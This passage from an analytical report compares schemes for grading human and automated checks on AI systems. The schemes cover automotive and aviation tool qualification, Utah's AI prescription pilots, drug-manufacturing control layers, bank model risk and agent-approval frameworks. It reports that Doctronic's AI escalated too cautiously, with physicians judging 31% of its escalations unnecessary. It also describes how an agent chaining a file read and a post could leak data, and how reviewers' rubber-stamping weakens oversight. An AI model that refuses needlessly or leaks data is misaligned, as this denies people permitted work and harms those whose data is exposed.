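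An LLM that writes code for a braking system is TI2. Its code then goes through a compiler, static analysis, tests and human review, so TD1 may be defensible if people wrote the tests from the requirements. If the same LLM wrote the tests, the code and the tests may contain the same misreading of a requirement, so confidence in detection should be rated lower, at TD2 or TD3.

Errors in requirements are harder to catch than errors in code. If an LLM drafts a requirement with the wrong braking distance, programmers will implement that distance, and tests based on the requirement will pass. Drafting requirements should therefore probably be rated TD2 or TD3 unless someone reviews each one against an independent source. Improving downstream checks is more practical than qualifying the LLM, which would be difficult because a record of past use loses its value when the vendor updates the model,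 and no vendor has built a general-purpose LLM to a safety standard.

### An LLM that reviews safety requirements

NVIDIA has started by giving AI the easier role of reviewer. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe the company's review tool in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, slides for a June workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-related systems. The tool checks whether the software requirements for NVIDIA's vehicle operating system are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down into smaller requirements. It can flag a requirement but cannot edit one.

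The slides divide the tool's work into eight phases. Five use conventional software, two are mixed, and one consists mainly of LLM analysis. For each phase, the developers ask which errors could reach the output and what would stop them. A missed defect is the most serious error, because engineers might discover it only late in development. The developers therefore tune the tool to miss as little as possible and accept more false alarms, reasoning that an unnecessary second look takes little effort.

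They rate the tool TI2 because it could mask an error, and TD1 because of safeguards in the tool, restrictions on how engineers use it, and later development steps. They expect these ratings to result in TCL1. The tool's findings may support the case that the requirements are adequate but must not be the only evidence.

TD1 depends on that last condition, that people still review the requirements properly. Di Miscio and Saracino list automation bias and complacency among the risks, and the slides give no miss rate for either the tool or the reviewers. They also estimate that checking documents against one another creates tens of millions of pairs, far too many for manual review. If only the tool examines a pair, no human reviewer would catch a miss, so TD1 would need support from some other later step.

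NVIDIA plans to use these LLM reviewers later to catch errors made by LLMs that write requirements, with people overseeing both. The rating would then need to be reassessed, because two LLMs often miss the same errors.

### Tool qualification in aviation

Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a tool must be qualified if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. DO-330, a companion document from the standards body RTCA, sets out what qualification involves at each of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

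| Software level | Tool's output becomes part of the software | Tool checks the software and justifies dropping other work too | Tool only checks the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An LLM that wrote unverified level A code would need qualification at TQL-1, which requires about as much rigour as the flight software itself. If engineers carry out every required verification activity on that code, the LLM needs no qualification. In that case, the saving comes only from drafting. An airline supplier that also wants to save on verification has to qualify the tool.

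The middle column covers a case that is easy to overlook with LLMs. Suppose a model reviews code and the supplier, encouraged by the results, also drops a separate test. The supplier now relies on the tool for more than the activity it automates, so at levels A and B the tool moves from TQL-5 to TQL-4. A hospital could apply the same rule whenever somebody proposes to cut a second check because the first seems to work well.

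TQL-5's requirements are light because a checking tool can only miss an error that someone else has made. They include evidence that the tool does what its users need in their own setting, but no statistical limit on misses. This is reasonable for a conventional tool with fixed rules, but users of an LLM reviewer mainly need to know what share of errors it misses.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is running some of the clearest experiments in relaxing checks on deployed AI systems. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a licensing authority to waive particular state rules for one company for a limited time. The office's agreement with its partners, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), gives Nolla Health 12 months to offer AI prescriptions for acne. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the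 AI's outputs cause.

The pilot limits the worst credible consequence before it grades any checks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, not tablets such as isotretinoin. Fixed rules, called hard stops, block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

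Physician review then loosens in three stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. The state's FAQ differs on some details. It requires two independent physicians in the first stage and monthly samples of at least 10% in the last. It also lets a pilot apply to leave the first stage only after "hundreds of cases", with at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians and no missed hard stops.

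Two other companies, Doctronic and Legion Health, renew existing prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review 250 patients' renewals before they are issued, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The table applies the rule of three to these numbers.

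| Pilot | Patients reviewed | Highest error rate consistent with no errors (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health, first stage | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla Health, first two stages | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, first stage | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, first two stages | 1,250 | 0.24% |

For an acne cream, 0.6% may well be good enough, but the pilots do not require an error-free run. If a physician disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, Nolla Health would still reach 95% agreement, and the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%.

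The rule on hard stops sounds stricter, but how strict it is depends on how many patients should trigger one. If ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered a stop and the software stopped all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients. If it stopped all 50 such patients among 500, that upper limit would be 5.8%. Testing the rules on planted cases would give much stronger evidence with little effort, and the state has outside experts stress-test the guardrails.

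The original rule for Doctronic had a similar weakness. The company could apply to leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total across a list of 191 drugs, an average of little more than one per drug. The list includes both vitamin C and apixaban, a blood thinner. The office has since removed two drugs from the list and changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately after 250 prescriptions. This is close to dividing outputs into classes, but the threshold is the same for every group, however dangerous its drugs.

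The pass marks vary between companies. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000. The policy office says it demands more evidence when harm would be greater or harder to undo.

### What Doctronic's first results show

Doctronic has published results for its first five months, all from the stage in which physicians approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

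Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would approve 720. The first physician would question about 65 of these, and neither physician would accept about 22. Doctronic's result would fail a 95% agreement threshold if only the first physician's judgment counted, but pass if either physician's approval was enough, so a regulator has to choose the measure before seeing the data. The second measure is also generous by design, because the second physician saw only the disagreements and so could raise the agreement rate but never lower it.

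The AI was also often too cautious. Physicians considered 31% of its clinical escalations unnecessary, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. Doing so would probably increase the number of wrong approvals, and they would need to be counted again.

After about three months, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. The absence of serious incidents does not show how the AI would perform alone, because a physician was still approving every renewal.

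In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because physicians were still reviewing every case. The American College of Physicians objects to the next step, arguing that the AI's agreement with physicians does not by itself show that it is safe to use independently.

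The objection is strong because the physicians judged each case from information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, it and the physician could make the same mistake. A reviewer who approves everything also produces perfect agreement. The State of Utah has told the board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If that rate is around 91%, a company that has to show 98% or 99% agreement may succeed mainly because its reviewers defer to the AI. Planting a few wrong recommendations among the real ones would show whether they do. The state has started an independent evaluation, which addresses the separate problem that the first reviewers worked for Doctronic.

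Judged by IEC 61508, the pilots measure the wrong component. They estimate how often the AI errs, then remove most of the human check if the rate is low enough. The standard allows little credit for a control system not built to safety requirements, however well it has performed. Once physicians read only 10% of renewals, they will never see about nine in ten of the AI's errors. The remaining checks are the fixed rules, the pharmacist, and the patient's right to ask for a physician, and the pilots do not set a miss rate for any of them.

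This scheme has better rules than most for tightening checks after they have been loosened. If a severe adverse event occurs in an acne or physiotherapy pilot, the company must report it within 24 hours, and the system returns to full physician review. A company that misses a benchmark cannot advance, rather than just getting more time.

### Seven control layers in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers already have to validate the computer systems that affect product quality. *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making* (Bechmann and Albrechtsen, 2026) proposes how to do this when an LLM makes decisions covered by good manufacturing practice (GMP), such as reviewing batch records or sorting complaints. The article appeared in the magazine of the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE).

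| Layer | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input guardrails | Reject an invalid batch number | Fewer errors |
| 2. Domain knowledge | Retrieve the relevant procedure for the model | Fewer errors |
| 3. Choice of model | Prefer a vendor that documents its changes | Fewer errors |
| 4. Fine-tuning | Train the model on approved examples | Fewer errors |
| 5. Output guardrails | Compare drug names and batch numbers with the source | Catches errors |
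| 6. Monitoring | Give a person and the system the same sample of cases | Reveals a decline |
| 7. Explainability and transparency | Log the result of every step | Helps people investigate |

The last column is an interpretation, and it suggests that counting the layers as seven protections would be misleading. Most of them make errors rarer or help people learn from them. Only the fifth consists mainly of checks on an output before it takes effect, although the sixth can also send doubtful cases to a person.

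Bechmann and Albrechtsen say that manufacturers should choose layers according to risk and that not every use needs all seven, but they do not say which risks call for which layers. They recommend an LLM judge only as a supplement, because two models can have overlapping weaknesses. They also suggest running several copies of the same model and comparing the answers, but this would not catch errors that every copy makes.

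Unusually, they set a standard for misses: the new system should miss no more quality problems than the process it replaces. Railway engineers have long used a similar principle, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the old one. Manufacturers using this standard don't have to decide how much harm is tolerable, but they must measure how often the old process misses problems, which many companies have never done. If inspectors currently miss 10% of defects, the new system would have to catch 29 defects in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer. The standard also allows the LLM to miss far too many defects if the inspectors already do.

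Their monitoring has an advantage over Utah's reviews if the person assesses each sampled case without seeing the system's answer, because automation bias then cannot inflate the agreement rate. The article reports no results from a factory, and notes that some regulators are considering banning LLMs from GMP decisions because their outputs vary.

### Model risk in banks

US banks have graded the checks on their models for years. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that asked banks to match the rigour of validation to a model's use and importance. People independent of the developers examine the model's design, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with what happened.

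In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this with revised guidance, which keeps the risk-based approach but excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that uses an LLM to draft credit memos must still manage the risk under its general duties, but the guidance contains no instructions for doing so.

Extending the old method would not be straightforward. When a model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, the bank can count the defaults a year later. But to find out whether a memo left out a lawsuit against the borrower, somebody has to check the memo against its sources. EnterpriseVal partly addresses this problem by having people grade samples of the output.

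### Approval for an agent's riskier actions

AI companies often grade an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them. OpenAI's 2025 guide to building agents advises developers to rate each tool the agent can use as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger an automatic check or a request for human approval. For actions such as large refunds, the guide recommends human oversight until developers have more confidence in the agent.

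Reversibility works much like the possibility of avoiding harm in a risk graph. Actions are also easier to grade than text, because software can recognise a command to delete a database before it runs, whereas a sentence with a wrong dose looks like any other sentence. The grading can still fail when individually harmless actions combine. Reading a confidential file changes nothing and posting a message may be routine, but an agent that does one after the other can cause an irreversible leak.

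The guide doesn't specify how often the person approving an action may miss a bad one, or how much evidence is enough for confidence. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all its permission prompts, so asking for approval is weak protection unless the requests are rare.

### The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes a fuller scheme for organisations with many agents. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The framework starts from what an agent can do, such as run code, search the internet or make payments. It then lists the known risks of each capability and the controls for each risk.

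Developers rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The organisation sets a minimum for both, and only risks that reach both minimums need specific controls. The controls have three levels:

- Level 0, which developers must adopt as written;
- Level 1, which they should adopt or adapt;
- Level 2, which the framework recommends for high-risk systems.

Two invented agents show how this works. One searches the web and writes research reports, and the other builds web applications for people who cannot program.

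| | Research agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that could apply | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact and likelihood | 3 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Risks that need controls | 10 | 25 |

The research agent's ten risks lead to 17 controls. The coding agent has more risks above its threshold, partly because it can do more and partly because its owner chose a lower threshold. The risk that the coding agent deletes files or database tables scores only 3 for impact, because the agent is restricted to releasing applications to a test environment and cannot release them to real users.

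Because the research agent's thresholds set separate minimums for impact and likelihood, they can exempt a catastrophic risk from specific controls when it is only moderately likely. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 needs no specific control, but one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 does. IEEE 1012's example matrix avoids this by giving a catastrophic error at least level 3 of 4, even when it is infrequent.

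Khoo and colleagues ask organisations to judge the risk that remains after applying controls, and to add more controls if that risk is unacceptable. This resembles the last step of risk reduction in IEC 61508, but without a calculation. They warn that a filter trained on past attacks may not recognise new ones, but the scheme does not require any control to meet a stated miss rate. They leave testing whether the controls work to future research.

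### Verification layers that start from cost

Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) is an August blog post by an employee who helps companies modernise old software and who labels the post as opinion. It begins with an agent that took five minutes to write more than 2,500 words about one old COBOL program. The customer's experts skimmed the first lines and said the text looked good.

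The post arranges checks in levels by what they cost and what they prove. For documentation of old code, the cheapest check confirms that everything the document mentions exists in the program and that the document leaves out nothing in the program. At higher levels, an expert confirms the business rules in one module, and then in all modules or a representative sample. At the top level, software continuously compares the documentation with the running system. For new code, the levels range from checking that the code compiles to running the old and new systems on the same live traffic and counting the differences.

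The levels do not depend on consequence, so a company cannot use them to decide how far up to go. The post's requirement that every check produce a result is more useful. Asking an expert to confirm or correct each extracted rule produces a correction rate, whereas asking whether a long document is correct produces "looks good to me". According to the post, both take about the same time. The correction rate is an estimate of how often the model errs on the rules it extracted, which is one of the figures needed to calculate a permitted miss rate. Planting a few false rules in the list would also measure how many the expert misses.

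### The schemes compared

In none of these schemes is a tolerable frequency of harm used to calculate how many errors a check may miss. The manufacturing proposal comes closest, with its comparison to the old process, while Utah sets numbers for agreement with physicians. Several schemes specify what evidence would justify less checking. Of the schemes covered here, only Doctronic's pilot has published results from real use.

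| Scheme | What sets the grade | What check follows | Is a miss rate required? | What relaxes the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, for tools | Tool impact and error detection, then the ASIL | Tool qualification | No | Strong checks later in development |
| DO-178C and DO-330 | Software level and the tool's role | Qualification at one of five levels | No | Full verification of the tool's output |
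| Utah, acne treatment | Severity of harm and how hard it is to undo | Two physicians before issue, then later review, then samples | No rate, but no missed hard stops | At least 95% agreement with physicians |
| Utah, renewals | The same | A physician before issue, then later review, then samples | No | Doctronic: 250 prescriptions per drug group, benchmarks and state approval. Legion Health: over 98%, then over 99% agreement |
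| Seven control layers | Intended use and risk | A selection of the layers | No worse than the old process | No rule given |
| US bank guidance | The model's use and importance | Independent validation | No | Lower importance (generative AI is out of scope) |
| OpenAI's guide | Reversibility, permissions and money | An automatic check or human approval | No | Growing confidence, without a measure |
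| Agentic Risk and Capability Framework | Impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 | Controls at three levels | No | A rating below either minimum |
| Microsoft's verification layers | Cost and what each check proves | As many levels as the team chooses | No | No rule given |
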